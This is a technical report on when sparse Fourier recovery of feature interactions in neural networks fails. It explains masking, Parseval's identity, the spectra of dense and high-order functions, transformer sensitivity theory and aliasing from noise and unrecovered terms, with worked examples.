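# When Sparse Fourier Recovery of Model Interactions Fails: Dense Spectra, High-Order Terms and Noise

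## Fourier recovery from masked queries: what it computes and assumes

Sparse Fourier recovery is a way to find which features of an input, and which combinations of features, a neural network's output depends on. A researcher removes different subsets of the features, runs the network on what remains, and looks for a short formula that reproduces the outputs. Each term of the formula corresponds to one set of features. A term for two or more features represents an interaction, which is a joint effect that no sum of the features' separate effects can reproduce. The mathematics was developed in theoretical computer science decades ago, but its use at the scale of language models is recent. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) extended interaction methods from inputs of about 20 features to about 1,000.

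Almost anything a researcher can switch off can serve as a feature. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses one scheme for three kinds of masking: hiding parts of a prompt, leaving examples out of the training set, and disabling internal components such as attention heads (the units of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text). The algebra is the same in all three. Most of the examples below use words as features.

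### Masks and the value function

For a fixed input with features numbered 1 to n, a mask m is a string of n bits. A 1 in position i keeps feature i, and a 0 removes it, usually by replacing it with a placeholder token or a blurred patch. The value function f takes a mask and returns a single number read from the model.

The researcher chooses which number to use as the model's output. For a classifier, Kang and colleagues use the logit of one class, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. For generated text, they measure how probable the model's answer to the full input remains when part of that input is masked. In a study of attention heads in *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the model's accuracy on a set of history exam questions.

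In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) argue that a function of n bits does not oversimplify a network that takes real-valued inputs. Once the input is fixed, keeping or removing its features leaves exactly 2^n possible situations, and a function of n bits describes all of them. Any finding therefore applies only to f, which depends on the chosen input, placeholder and output score. A different placeholder may produce different interactions.

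### The Fourier transform on masks

The Boolean Fourier transform (also called the Walsh–Hadamard transform) rewrites f as a weighted sum of parity functions. Let k be another string of n bits, this time marking out a set of features. The parity function over k equals +1 when a mask keeps an even number of those features and −1 when it keeps an odd number. In symbols it is (−1)^⟨k,m⟩, where ⟨k,m⟩ counts the features of k that m keeps. The transform and its inverse are:

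F(k) = (1/2^n) Σₘ (−1)^⟨k,m⟩ f(m)

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨k,m⟩ F(k)

F(k) is the Fourier coefficient of the set k, and all 2^n coefficients together make up the spectrum. The first formula multiplies each output by the parity and averages the results over every mask. If the output tends to be high when the parity is +1 and low when it is −1, F(k) is large. The second formula rebuilds all 2^n outputs from the 2^n coefficients, so the transform loses no information.

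An example small enough to do by hand helps here. Kang and colleagues use the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where two words that sound negative make a positive phrase. Keep the other four words in place throughout and mask only "never" and "fails", so that n = 2 and there are four masks. Suppose the positive-class logit takes these (invented) values:

| Mask (never, fails) | Text the model receives | f |
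|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Her acting [MASK] [MASK] to impress | 4 |
| 1, 0 | Her acting never [MASK] to impress | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Her acting [MASK] fails to impress | −4 |
| 1, 1 | Her acting never fails to impress | 4 |

Each coefficient is a signed average of the last column, taken in the order of the rows:

- F(empty set) = (4 + 0 − 4 + 4)/4 = 1
- F(never) = (4 − 0 − 4 − 4)/4 = −1
- F(fails) = (4 + 0 + 4 − 4)/4 = 1
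- F(never, fails) = (4 − 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3

The coefficient of the pair is three times the size of either single-word coefficient, which reflects the double negative. The coefficient of the empty set is the mean output.

A kept feature contributes a −1 to the parity, so a negative coefficient on a single word means that keeping the word raises the score on average. Here, the two outputs with "never" have a mean of 2 and the two without it have a mean of 0, so keeping the word raises the score by 2 on average. This difference equals −2 times F(never), and game theorists call it the Banzhaf value of the feature.

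### Parseval's identity

Squared coefficients have a direct meaning, and most of what follows depends on it. Parseval's identity equates the average squared output with the sum of the squared coefficients:

(1/2^n) Σₘ f(m)² = Σₖ F(k)²

In the example, the left side is (16 + 0 + 16 + 16)/4 = 12, and the right side is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12.

O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derives the identity from how parities multiply. The product of the parities over two different sets is the parity over the features that belong to only one of them, because the shared features cancel. Any parity over a non-empty set is +1 on half of all masks and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. Squaring the Fourier sum and averaging over all masks therefore eliminates every cross term and leaves the sum of the squared coefficients.

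The variance of f is the average squared output minus the squared mean, and the mean is the coefficient of the empty set. Take that one term away from both sides and the result is:

Var(f) = Σ F(k)², summed over all non-empty k

The spectral energy outside the constant term equals the variance of the model's output when each mask is equally likely. For the review sentence, this variance is 12 − 1 = 11, and the pair accounts for 9 of it, or 82%.

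Because each mask is equally likely, a mask over 100 words nearly always keeps between 35 and 65 of them. The variance in Parseval's identity therefore mostly reflects texts with about half their words masked. The intact text is only one of 2^100 masks, so a formula can be accurate on average and still be noticeably wrong about it.

### Order, sparsity and the tail

The order of a coefficient, called "degree" in the SPEX papers, is the number of features in its set. In the example, the energy is 2 at order 1 and 9 at order 2.

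A spectrum is sparse when a few coefficients hold most of the energy, and dense when the energy is spread over very many. Kang and colleagues define sparsity slightly differently, as F(k) ≈ 0 for most k. The energy definition is safer when there are many features, because nearly all the coefficients can be close to zero and still together hold a good part of the variance. With 100 features there are about 10^30 coefficients, and a billion coefficients of size 0.00001 have a combined energy of 0.1, which is a tenth of the total if the variance is 1.

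The tail is the energy in the coefficients that a recovery does not find, so it depends on the method and the number of queries as well as on the function.

A function's order and the density of its spectrum are different properties. The parity over all 100 words of a text has order 100, the maximum, but only one non-zero Fourier coefficient. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2026) states that, among functions whose only outputs are +1 and −1, those with a single non-zero coefficient are exactly the parities and their negatives, over any set of features. If a score instead has Fourier coefficients of equal size for every pair of the 100 words and zero for everything else, its order is only 2, but its energy is spread over 4,950 pairs, with about 0.02% in each.

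A function can also be both dense and high-order. If the output is 1 on one particular mask and 0 on all the others, all 2^n coefficients have the same magnitude, and most have order near n/2 because most sets of features are about that size. Density and high order cause different problems in practice. A method that only considers interactions up to order 5 cannot find the 100-word parity, however many queries it makes. The all-pairs score is well within that limit but is hard to recover because it has too many terms.

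### Why nobody queries every mask, and what replaces the missing queries

Computing the transform as written requires the model's output for all 2^n masks. In the attention-head study, Butler and colleagues treated 96 heads as features, and each mask took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. Their 5,000 masks took roughly two and a half hours, while all 2^96 would take about 4 × 10^21 years.

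Real query budgets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. In Kang and colleagues' largest setting, an input with 37 to 92 features gets 27,648 masks. For 64 features, that is about one in every 670 trillion possible masks.

Each query supplies one linear equation, and the unknowns are the 2^n coefficients. With so few equations, endlessly many different spectra fit the measured outputs perfectly, and the data alone give no reason to prefer any of them. Something has to make up for the missing equations. Recovery methods use two assumptions about the spectrum:

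1. It is sparse, so only a small number of coefficients are worth finding.
2. It is low-order, so the large coefficients involve few features each.

The second assumption, a limit on order, reduces the number of candidates. With 100 features there are about 79 million sets of up to five features, compared with about 10^30 sets of any size. Under the first assumption, only a few of the 79 million have sizeable coefficients, so it is plausible that some 20,000 queries, the figure Butler and colleagues give for SPEX with 100 features, are enough to find them. Both assumptions are needed, because a low-order function may still have 79 million sizeable coefficients, and the few terms of a sparse function with no limit on order could be any of the 10^30 sets.

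Kang and colleagues say that earlier theory and their own experiments "establish" these assumptions for deep networks. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, at least if it covers every network and every input, because the theoretical results depend on conditions that a given model may not meet on a given prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists some of these conditions for a related kind of interaction, built from logical ANDs and ORs instead of parities. One is that the network makes no real use of extremely high-order interactions, which is close to assuming what a user would like to know. Another is that the average response falls steadily as more of the input is masked.

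A function that is sparse in ANDs can also be very dense in Fourier terms. A single AND over d features, written in parities, has 2^d coefficients of equal size. That gives a manageable eight terms for three features, but about a million for 20.

### Two families of method

SPEX is one of the methods that design their masks. It queries the model on structured groups of masks, chosen so that many coefficients add together in a known pattern (aliasing). A decoder borrowed from error-correcting codes then tries to identify the large coefficient in each sum.

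The other family draws masks at random and fits a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the model's output on any mask. LASSO fits a linear regression over a list of candidate terms, with a penalty that pushes most of their weights to zero. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

Both families produce a surrogate f̂ with its own coefficients F̂(k), and the interactions a user sees are the surrogate's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ProxySPEX because even if it extracts the trees' interactions perfectly, the model's may differ. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, can add a correction estimated from the surrogate's errors. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, though the correction becomes unreliable for larger inputs and higher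 interaction orders.

### Held-out R²

The usual measure of how well a surrogate matches the model is R², which the SPEX papers call faithfulness:

R² = 1 − Σₘ (f̂(m) − f(m))² / Σₘ (f(m) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the mean of f over all masks. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts f̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Summing over all masks is infeasible, so one estimates R² on random masks that were not used to build the surrogate. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 of these per input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000.

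Parseval's identity turns this prediction score into a statement about coefficients. The transform is linear, so the error function f̂ − f has coefficients F̂(k) − F(k). Apply the identity to that function: its average square over masks equals the sum of (F̂(k) − F(k))². Zhang and colleagues prove the same equality in the form of distances, with the distance between two functions on uniform masks equal to the distance between their spectra. The denominator of R², divided by the number of masks, is the variance. The factor 2^n cancels, and what remains is:

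1 − R² = Σₖ (F̂(k) − F(k))² / Var(f)

The unexplained share of the variance is the sum of the squared coefficient errors divided by the variance. If the recovery misses a set k, F̂(k) is zero and the set adds F(k)² to this sum, so the entire tail of missed coefficients counts as error. If it reports a set whose true coefficient is zero, that set adds F̂(k)². Any error in estimating a nonzero coefficient, including the constant one, also adds its square.

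In the review sentence, a surrogate with the correct constant and single-word coefficients but without the pair misses 9 of the 11 units of energy and gets R² = 0.18. A surrogate that omits only the coefficient for "never" gets R² = 0.91. Butler and colleagues remark that high faithfulness implies accurate coefficients. This holds for the total error, but a surrogate can score 0.91 while missing a real effect entirely.

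Kang and colleagues write under "Limitations" that "without an underlying sparse structure, SPEX can fail". The formula quantifies this failure for both families. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the R² of a much longer list on the sentiment and image-captioning tasks. For the all-pairs score over 100 words, however, even 200 exactly correct coefficients hold only 200/4,950 of the energy, so R² is 0.04.

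## Which model behaviours have dense or high-order spectra

A score that depends equally on every pair of 100 words is easy to write down but probably rare in practice. Before running 20,000 queries, a researcher would like to know whether a small number of Fourier coefficients can capture the score being studied. Four simple functions cover most of the cases that matter, and their spectra are easy to work out by hand.

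### Four spectra

Parity is the simplest case. A parity over d features, like the 100-word parity in the previous section, has a single non-zero coefficient, of order d. A method that stops at order 5 therefore recovers nothing from a parity over six features.

An AND is 1 when a mask keeps all d of its features and 0 otherwise. Write χᵢ for the parity over feature i alone, which is −1 if the mask keeps the feature and +1 if it removes it. Then (1 − χᵢ)/2 equals 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a removed one, and the AND is the product of d such factors:

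AND(m) = (1 − χ₁)/2 × (1 − χ₂)/2 × … × (1 − χ_d)/2

Multiplying out the product gives 2^d terms, one for each subset of the d features, with coefficients of +2^−d or −2^−d. For d = 10, there are 1,024 coefficients, each about 0.001 in magnitude. Most subsets of ten features have about five members, so the energy centres on order 5.

Random masks also rarely trigger an AND of many features. Only 1 uniform mask in 1,024 keeps all the features of a ten-feature AND, so 20,000 random queries trigger it about 20 times. With 20 features, the rate is about one mask in a million, and 98% of such query sets would never trigger the AND. Large effects can therefore go unnoticed. Suppose a score rises by 4 when all ten features of an AND are present, and by 1 when another word is present. The AND has an energy of 0.016 and the single word 0.25, so a surrogate that leaves out the AND still gets R² = 0.94,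 although it is wrong by almost 4 on the intact text.

The majority function is +1 when a mask keeps more than half of an odd number of features and −1 otherwise. With 101 features, the size of each single-feature coefficient equals the probability that the feature decides the output, which happens when the mask keeps exactly 50 of the other 100. That probability is about 0.080, so order 1 holds about 64% of the variance (101 × 0.080²). The remaining variance declines slowly with order. Order 3 has 11%, spread over 166,650 coefficients, order 5 has 5%, spread over 79 million, and the orders above 5 have 20% in total. The even orders are empty by symmetry. A recovery can therefore find the 101 single-feature terms and practically nothing else. Raising the threshold from half of the features to all of them turns majority into an AND.

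A random function assigns each of the 2^n masks an independent random value, +1 or −1. Each Fourier coefficient is then an average of 2^n random signs, so its typical size is 2^(−n/2) whatever its order, and the spectrum is flat. No trained model is a random function, but anything that shifts the output unpredictably from one mask to the next adds a similar flat component to the spectrum.

| Function | Non-zero coefficients | Variance at orders 1 to 5 | R² from the best 200 coefficients |
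|---|---|---|---|
| Parity over 10 features | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| AND over 10 features | 1,024 | 62% | 0.20 |
| Majority over 101 features | 2^100 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Random function of 20 features | about a million | 2% | 0.003 |

The 0.65 for majority is slightly more than the 64% at order 1 because the coefficient over all 101 features is as large as a single-feature coefficient.

### The choice of output

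The same model on the same masks can have a sparse or dense spectrum depending on which output the researcher analyses. Suppose, hypothetically, that an answer depends on ten words and that masking any one of them divides the answer's probability by ten. Each masked word then lowers the log-probability by the same amount, so the log-probability is a sum with all its variance at order 1 and ten coefficients to find. The probability is a product of ten factors, much like an AND. Multiplying it out puts only 4% of the variance at order 1 and spreads the rest over about a thousand coefficients centred on order 4.

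Scoring an answer as right or wrong has a similar effect. If 101 words each add the same amount to the log-odds of the correct answer, the log-odds have 101 coefficients. If the answer flips from wrong to right at the halfway point, the 0/1 score is the majority function of those words. The best R² that 200 terms can reach drops from 1 for the log-odds to 0.65 for the score. Averaging over many questions, as in the attention-head study by Butler and colleagues, should reduce this effect if the answers to different questions flip at different points.

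Using log-probabilities also carries a risk because they have no lower bound. If one mask in a hundred lowers the log-probability from −1 to −27, that adds 6.7 units of variance, and the recovery will mostly describe the difference between an unlikely answer and an extremely unlikely one. When the model saturates at the top, giving its answer a probability of 0.99 on nearly every mask, all the variance comes from the few masks that remove the evidence.

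### Features and masks

Redundant features produce that saturated pattern. If a document names a drug three times and any one mention is enough for the answer, the score is an OR over three features. An OR is an AND with the masked and unmasked states swapped (*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, 2024). The swap only changes signs in the Fourier sum, apart from the constant term, so an OR over ten features has 1,023 non-constant coefficients, each the same size as in an AND. Treating all the copies as one feature reduces them to a single non-constant term.

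Splitting text too finely creates ANDs between the pieces of a word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses words as features because models split words into tokens differently. For example, "Elements" is two tokens in Llama-2-7B and one in Qwen3-8B. Using words can also make the spectrum sparser. Suppose two words interact, each has three tokens, and losing any token makes its word unreadable. With words as features, the interaction is an AND over two features, which has four coefficients and is active on 1 mask in 4. With tokens as features, it is an AND over six features, which has 64 coefficients and is active on 1 mask in 64.

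Masking itself causes problems in long inputs, because a uniform mask over a 100-word prompt removes about 50 words, and generative models see little text like that in training. Qin and colleagues review the usual replacements for masked content and find a weakness in each. A mean or zero value can add an artificial signal, such as a grey or black dot in an image, and blurring leaves the coarse shapes in place. They choose a mask token instead, arguing that it introduces no such artefacts. That is plausible for their example, which removes "green" from "He is a green hand", but much less plausible when half the words are missing.

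The effect of half-masking a prompt on the spectrum depends on how the model fails. If the model answers properly only when at least 70 of the 100 words remain, about 4 in 100,000 uniform masks keep enough words, so 20,000 queries will include fewer than one such mask on average. The recovered spectrum then describes how the model handles garbled text. If its answers to garbled text are also erratic, the spectrum starts to resemble that of a random function.

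### Average sensitivity

There is a theoretical argument that transformers should favour low orders. It rests on a quantity called average sensitivity, which Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define by flipping one feature at a time. Change feature i from kept to removed or back, square the change in the output, add this up over all features, divide by four, and average over all masks:

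as(f) = (1/2^n) Σₘ (1/4) Σᵢ (f(m) − f(m with feature i flipped))²

For a function whose outputs are all +1 or −1, this is the average number of features whose flip would reverse the output.

The link to the spectrum takes two steps. Flipping feature i reverses the sign of every parity that includes i and leaves the others alone, so by Parseval's identity the feature contributes the sum of F(k)² over all sets k that contain it. Adding up over features counts each set once for every member, which gives

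as(f) = Σₖ |k| F(k)²

where |k| is the order of k. Dividing by the variance yields the average order of the energy. The review sentence from the previous section has energy 2 at order 1 and 9 at order 2, so its average sensitivity is 20 and its average order is 20/11, or 1.8.

Average sensitivity is 10 for parity over ten features and about 10 for a random function of 20 features. Majority over 101 features has an average sensitivity of 8, even though most of its energy is at order 1, because its long tail of higher-order terms raises the average. The AND over ten features has an average sensitivity of only 0.005, since its output almost never changes. But its variance is also tiny, so its average order is 5. A low average sensitivity therefore suggests low order only when the output varies a fair amount.

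Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer with high average sensitivity is fragile. To be sensitive to every bit of a long input, it needs very large weights or very large amplification in layer normalization, the step that rescales activations. A small random change to the weights tends to destroy that amplification. For a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change produces a large error once the input is long enough. Training is therefore unlikely to find and keep such an isolated solution. The theorem does not imply this fragility for majority, whose average sensitivity grows only like √n.

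Their experiments agree. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, and the fragility rose steadily with length for parity but stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority and two simpler functions. They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random 10-bit function, and the networks' outputs on the remaining inputs made the whole function less sensitive than the original. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, had already found the same bias toward less sensitive functions in transformers with random weights. The bias was stronger than in LSTMs, an older kind of sequence model.

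Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most about √n on inputs of n bits, up to logarithmic factors. Each attention head computes a ratio of two sums that are linear in the input bits. The output then depends on a fixed set of polynomial conditions on those sums, however long the input is, and an earlier theorem limits how sensitive such conditions can be. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, so one layer cannot compute it. Four layers can, with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalization.

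For anyone planning a recovery, the four-layer construction matters more than the one-layer limit, because language models have dozens of layers and their architecture therefore doesn't rule out parity. The remaining reason to doubt that they compute it is Hahn and Rofin's argument that training tends to avoid it. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that this argument covers very long inputs, applies to encoders and not to the decoders behind most chatbots, and concerns the shape of the training loss, not the path that training takes.

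### Where the sensitivity argument stops

Low average sensitivity leaves plenty of room for high-order terms. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of 4 bits out of 40, and the networks learned it almost perfectly, even with wrong labels in the training data. A function that depends on k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k, however long the input is, so a parity over a few features has low average sensitivity. Parity over 8 of 101 words and majority over all 101 have nearly the same average sensitivity, but the parity has a single coefficient, at order 8, while the majority has most of its energy at order 1 and a tail with too many coefficients to list.

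Written reasoning weakens the argument further. Hahn and Rofin found that parity is easy for a transformer that writes down the running result after each bit, because each step then depends on only a few earlier symbols. Their fragility measure stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. A score taken at the end of a chain of reasoning could therefore be of very high order.

The theorems also cover only changes to the input text. Neither paper has results for switching off attention heads, which changes the network instead, or for leaving out training examples. In those settings, low order is an empirical guess.

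### When ANDs are provably sparse

A separate line of work tries to prove sparsity directly, for AND interactions. Any value function is a sum of AND terms, each with a strength that applies when all of its features are present. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, show that only a limited number of these strengths can be large if the network meets three conditions:

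1. No AND interaction involves more than M features, for some M below n.
2. The output, averaged over all masks that keep m features, never falls as m grows.
3. That average does not collapse under masking. With m′ features kept instead of m, it is still at least (m′/m)^p times as high, for some constant p. (The output here is measured from its value on the fully masked input.)

Each condition has exceptions. A model that adds up a column of numbers needs every number, which violates the limit on order. Ren and colleagues regard an AND over 100 features as an overfitted pattern that networks rarely learn, which seems fair for image recognition but not for exact calculation. They also mention a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. This is a high-order OR, which expands into many ANDs.

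A model's average output does not consistently rise with the number of features kept when extra words lower the model's confidence, as with a prompt full of distractors, or when the output oscillates as features are added. Ren and colleagues give parity and a sine wave as examples.

Collapse under masking is the most worrying exception in long prompts. If the score with half of the features kept is 1% of the full score, p must be at least 6.6. The proven limit on the number of large interactions grows roughly like n^p. For ten features, n^p is about four million, while only 1,024 interactions exist, so the theorem still holds but no longer rules anything out.

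The proof's limit on the number of large interactions is loose even when its conditions hold, and measurements support sparsity much better than the proof does. Ren and colleagues tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each as features. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the condition of a rising average, with p around 0.9 to 1.5. For these, the theory allowed 184 to 293 large interactions on average, up to 29% of all possible interactions, but the models had only about 30 to 50. Sentences that failed the condition had 43 to 80 on average, which is still far from dense.

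The limit is also looser when positive and negative interactions cancel each other out, which is common. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compared pairs of language models on the same prompts. Between 2 and 22 interactions per prompt appeared in both models, and another 58 to 78 appeared in only one. The unshared interactions tended to be of higher order and largely cancelled each other out.

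### The 2026 checks on language models

Three papers from 2026 repeat the sparsity test on newer models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* tested all 1,024 masks of ten words per prompt, using 20 prompts for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models included Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In every combination, a few interactions were strong and the rest were close to zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, found the same with 20 inputs per setting, and report that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to explain an output. They also tracked the interactions during fine-tuning. The first thousand or so steps removed many high-order interactions that cancelled each other, and longer training brought such interactions back. Sparse recovery may therefore be harder on a heavily fine-tuned model than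 on the model it came from.

In a study covering 50 open models, Qin and colleagues report that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the output on every mask. That is still about 490 to 820 terms for their 13-word example question, which has 16,384 possible interactions. High-order interactions were the least stable under trivial changes to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers".

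All three papers allow OR terms as well as AND terms, which makes sparsity easier to achieve. Ten words give 1,024 outputs to match and about twice as many possible terms. The software splits each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimises the total strength of all the terms. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* and the fine-tuning study also let it discard noise at each mask, up to 1% of the gap between the intact and the fully masked output. The result is the sparsest description the software could find. The Fourier transform leaves no such choice, because each value function has exactly one spectrum.

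The theory does not fully cover ANDs and ORs used together either. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) states that nobody had proved sparsity for this combination. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* extends the proof from ANDs to ORs by swapping the masked and unmasked states, but this covers only ORs on their own, and the three conditions would also have to hold for the swapped function.

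The small number of masked words is a bigger limitation. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* masks at most ten chosen meaningful words and leaves the rest of the prompt in place, whereas a SPEX run over 100 words typically removes 50. The papers also measure log-odds, the scale on which evidence most naturally adds up. Their results are encouraging for explaining the log-odds of one token from ten chosen words, but they provide little evidence about accuracy scores, attention heads or a fully masked page of text.

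A function built from a few ANDs may still have many Fourier terms. Fifty ANDs over three words each produce at most 350 non-constant coefficients, but fifty over ten words each can produce about 51,000. A function with few Fourier terms can also require many ANDs. Parity over ten features needs one Fourier coefficient but 1,023 AND terms plus a constant, and the strongest AND term has a strength of 1,024 even though the output stays between −1 and +1. A check based on ANDs alone would class parity as too dense to recover, although a Fourier method with no limit on order needs to find only one coefficient.

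## How unrecovered terms add to measured ones: aliasing

A few thousand queries can yield exact sums of Fourier coefficients, but not the exact value of any single coefficient. SPEX treats such a sum as one coefficient, assuming the other terms in it are negligible. In a dense spectrum they are not, and aliasing makes the measured value wrong by their sum.

### The aliasing identity

The masks come from a matrix M of bits with b rows and n columns, where b is much smaller than n. Each mask is the sum of a subset of the rows modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0), and there are 2^b subsets. Kang and colleagues fill M with random bits and set b = 8, which gives 256 masks. If a string ℓ of b bits marks which rows are chosen, the mask is Mᵀℓ and the model's output on it is f(Mᵀℓ).

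These outputs form a small function of b bits, which has a Fourier transform of its own:

U(j) = (1/2^b) Σ_ℓ (−1)^⟨j,ℓ⟩ f(Mᵀℓ)

Now replace f with its Fourier sum. On the mask Mᵀℓ, the parity over a set k is (−1)^⟨k,Mᵀℓ⟩, which is the same as (−1)^⟨Mk,ℓ⟩. Collecting the terms gives

U(j) = Σₖ F(k) × (1/2^b) Σ_ℓ (−1)^⟨Mk+j,ℓ⟩

The inner average is a parity averaged over every string ℓ. It equals 1 if Mk = j. Otherwise it is 0, like the average of any parity over a non-empty set. That leaves the aliasing identity:

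U(j) = Σ F(k), summed over all k with Mk = j

Each U(j) is a bin, and every coefficient falls into exactly one bin. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli, 2013) builds a recovery algorithm on this property. If only a few coefficients are non-zero, many of them are the only non-zero coefficient in their bin, and the algorithm can identify them.

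With 100 features and 256 bins, each bin sums about 5 × 10^27 coefficients, of which only about 310,000 involve five features or fewer. The sum includes high-order terms even though SPEX looks for low-order ones. Unrecovered 50-word terms disturb the measured coefficient of a single word as much as unrecovered pairs with the same total energy.

### Three features and four masks

The smallest example has three features and queries only the four masks that keep an even number of them. (The rows of M are 110 and 101.)

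| Mask | Parity over {1} | Parity over {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1 | +1 |
| 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 011 | +1 | +1 |

The two columns are identical, so the four outputs cannot separate feature 1 from the pair {2, 3}. Similarly, feature 2 shares a bin with {1, 3}, feature 3 with {1, 2}, and the constant with the triple.

Suppose feature 1 and the pair {2, 3} each have a coefficient of 0.3 and all the others are zero. The bin then contains 0.6, and anyone who assumes that interactions are small will report twice the true effect of feature 1. If the pair's coefficient is −0.3 instead, the bin and all four measured outputs are 0, so the model seems not to respond to its input. But on the other four masks, which include the intact text, the output is +0.6 or −0.6.

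Statisticians have the same problem when they run only half of the possible combinations in an experiment. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST, works through a three-factor example in which the computed effect of one factor is its own effect plus the interaction of the other two. Engineers accept this under a "sparsity of effects" assumption. They can also choose which terms mix, which a random M over 100 words does not allow. For example, a typical design that runs a quarter of the combinations of six factors mixes single factors with three-factor interactions but not with pairs.

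Holding some words in place while masking others also causes aliasing. Scheibler and colleagues show that freezing some features adds together all the coefficients that differ only in those features, with signs that depend on the frozen pattern. The coefficient of 3 for "never" and "fails" in the review sentence came from masks that kept the other four words, so it is a signed sum of 16 coefficients of the full six-word function. The sparsity tests on ten words of a longer prompt have the same limitation. If the prompt has 100 words, each of the 1,024 coefficients in such a test is a signed sum of 2^90 coefficients of the full function, so the spectrum can be sparse in the ten-word test even if it is dense for the full prompt.

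### How much a tail adds to a bin

For a random M, two different sets of features k and k′ share a bin with probability 1/2^b. They share it only if all b rows of M give both sets the same parity, and each row does so independently with probability one half. *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) states this result, and *Fast Fourier Sparsity Testing* (Yaroslavtsev and Zhou, 2019) gives an equivalent one.

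Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to later work. The estimate below is this report's own calculation from the collision probability.

Let the tail have energy E, and pick one coefficient to measure. The interference is the sum of all the tail coefficients that share its bin. Square that sum and average over random choices of M. Each tail coefficient contributes F(k)² with probability 1/2^b, and together these contributions come to E/2^b. The square also contains products of different coefficients. SPEX queries each group of masks several times with a fixed set of features flipped throughout (a shift), which multiplies each coefficient in the bin by +1 or −1. If the shift is random, the products are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. So:

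expected squared interference = E/2^b

SPEX takes its shifts from an error-correcting code, and one of these shifts flips nothing. In that unshifted group, the products add about t²/4^b, where t is the tail's contribution to the output on the fully masked text. This is usually tiny, but not for the all-pairs score over 100 words. If its 4,950 coefficients are all positive and the variance is 1, each is about 0.014. A typical bin in the unshifted group sums about 19 of them to get about 0.27, almost 20 times the size of any single coefficient.

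Query noise follows the same rule. If each output carries independent noise of variance σ², a bin averages 2^b of these errors, each multiplied by +1 or −1, so its noise has variance σ²/2^b. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) derives this for the algorithm from which SPEX was developed, though it scales the coefficients differently. A tail of energy E therefore disturbs a single bin about as much as query noise of variance E would.

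Li and colleagues give each mask one noise value, which makes their noise a random function of the mask with a flat spectrum. Its coefficients add up in the bins just as a tail's do. Kang and colleagues describe their decoder as "treating interference as noise", but add that they do not understand how this noise behaves in practice.

A related effect, called noise folding, occurs when engineers reconstruct signals from few measurements. *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* (2011) shows that if a signal is noisy before it is measured, taking fewer measurements amplifies the noise in proportion. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) describes a similar but worse effect in signals with a tail, even without noise. Fewer measurements mean fewer recoverable terms, so the tail grows. For masks, reducing b by one doubles E/2^b even if E stays the same,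 and E will probably rise too.

A large tail also weakens theoretical guarantees. Amrollahi and colleagues give an algorithm whose squared error is, with high probability, at most slightly more than the tail energy, whatever form the tail takes. The tail here is everything outside the best k low-order coefficients. If it holds half of the variance and the error can exceed the tail energy by 10%, the guarantee is an R² of at least 0.45.

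### Which coefficients are lost

Suppose the total variance is 1 and the tail holds 0.5 of it. With b = 8 there are 256 bins, so the expected squared interference is 0.5/256, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.044. With b = 4 there are only 16 bins, and the standard deviation is 0.177.

The table shows how often interference of that size gives a bin the wrong sign, assuming the interference is normally distributed. This assumption is reasonable for a tail of very many small terms.

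| True coefficient | Share of variance | Wrong sign, b = 8 | Wrong sign, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 13% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.0003% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 25% | practically never | 0.2% |

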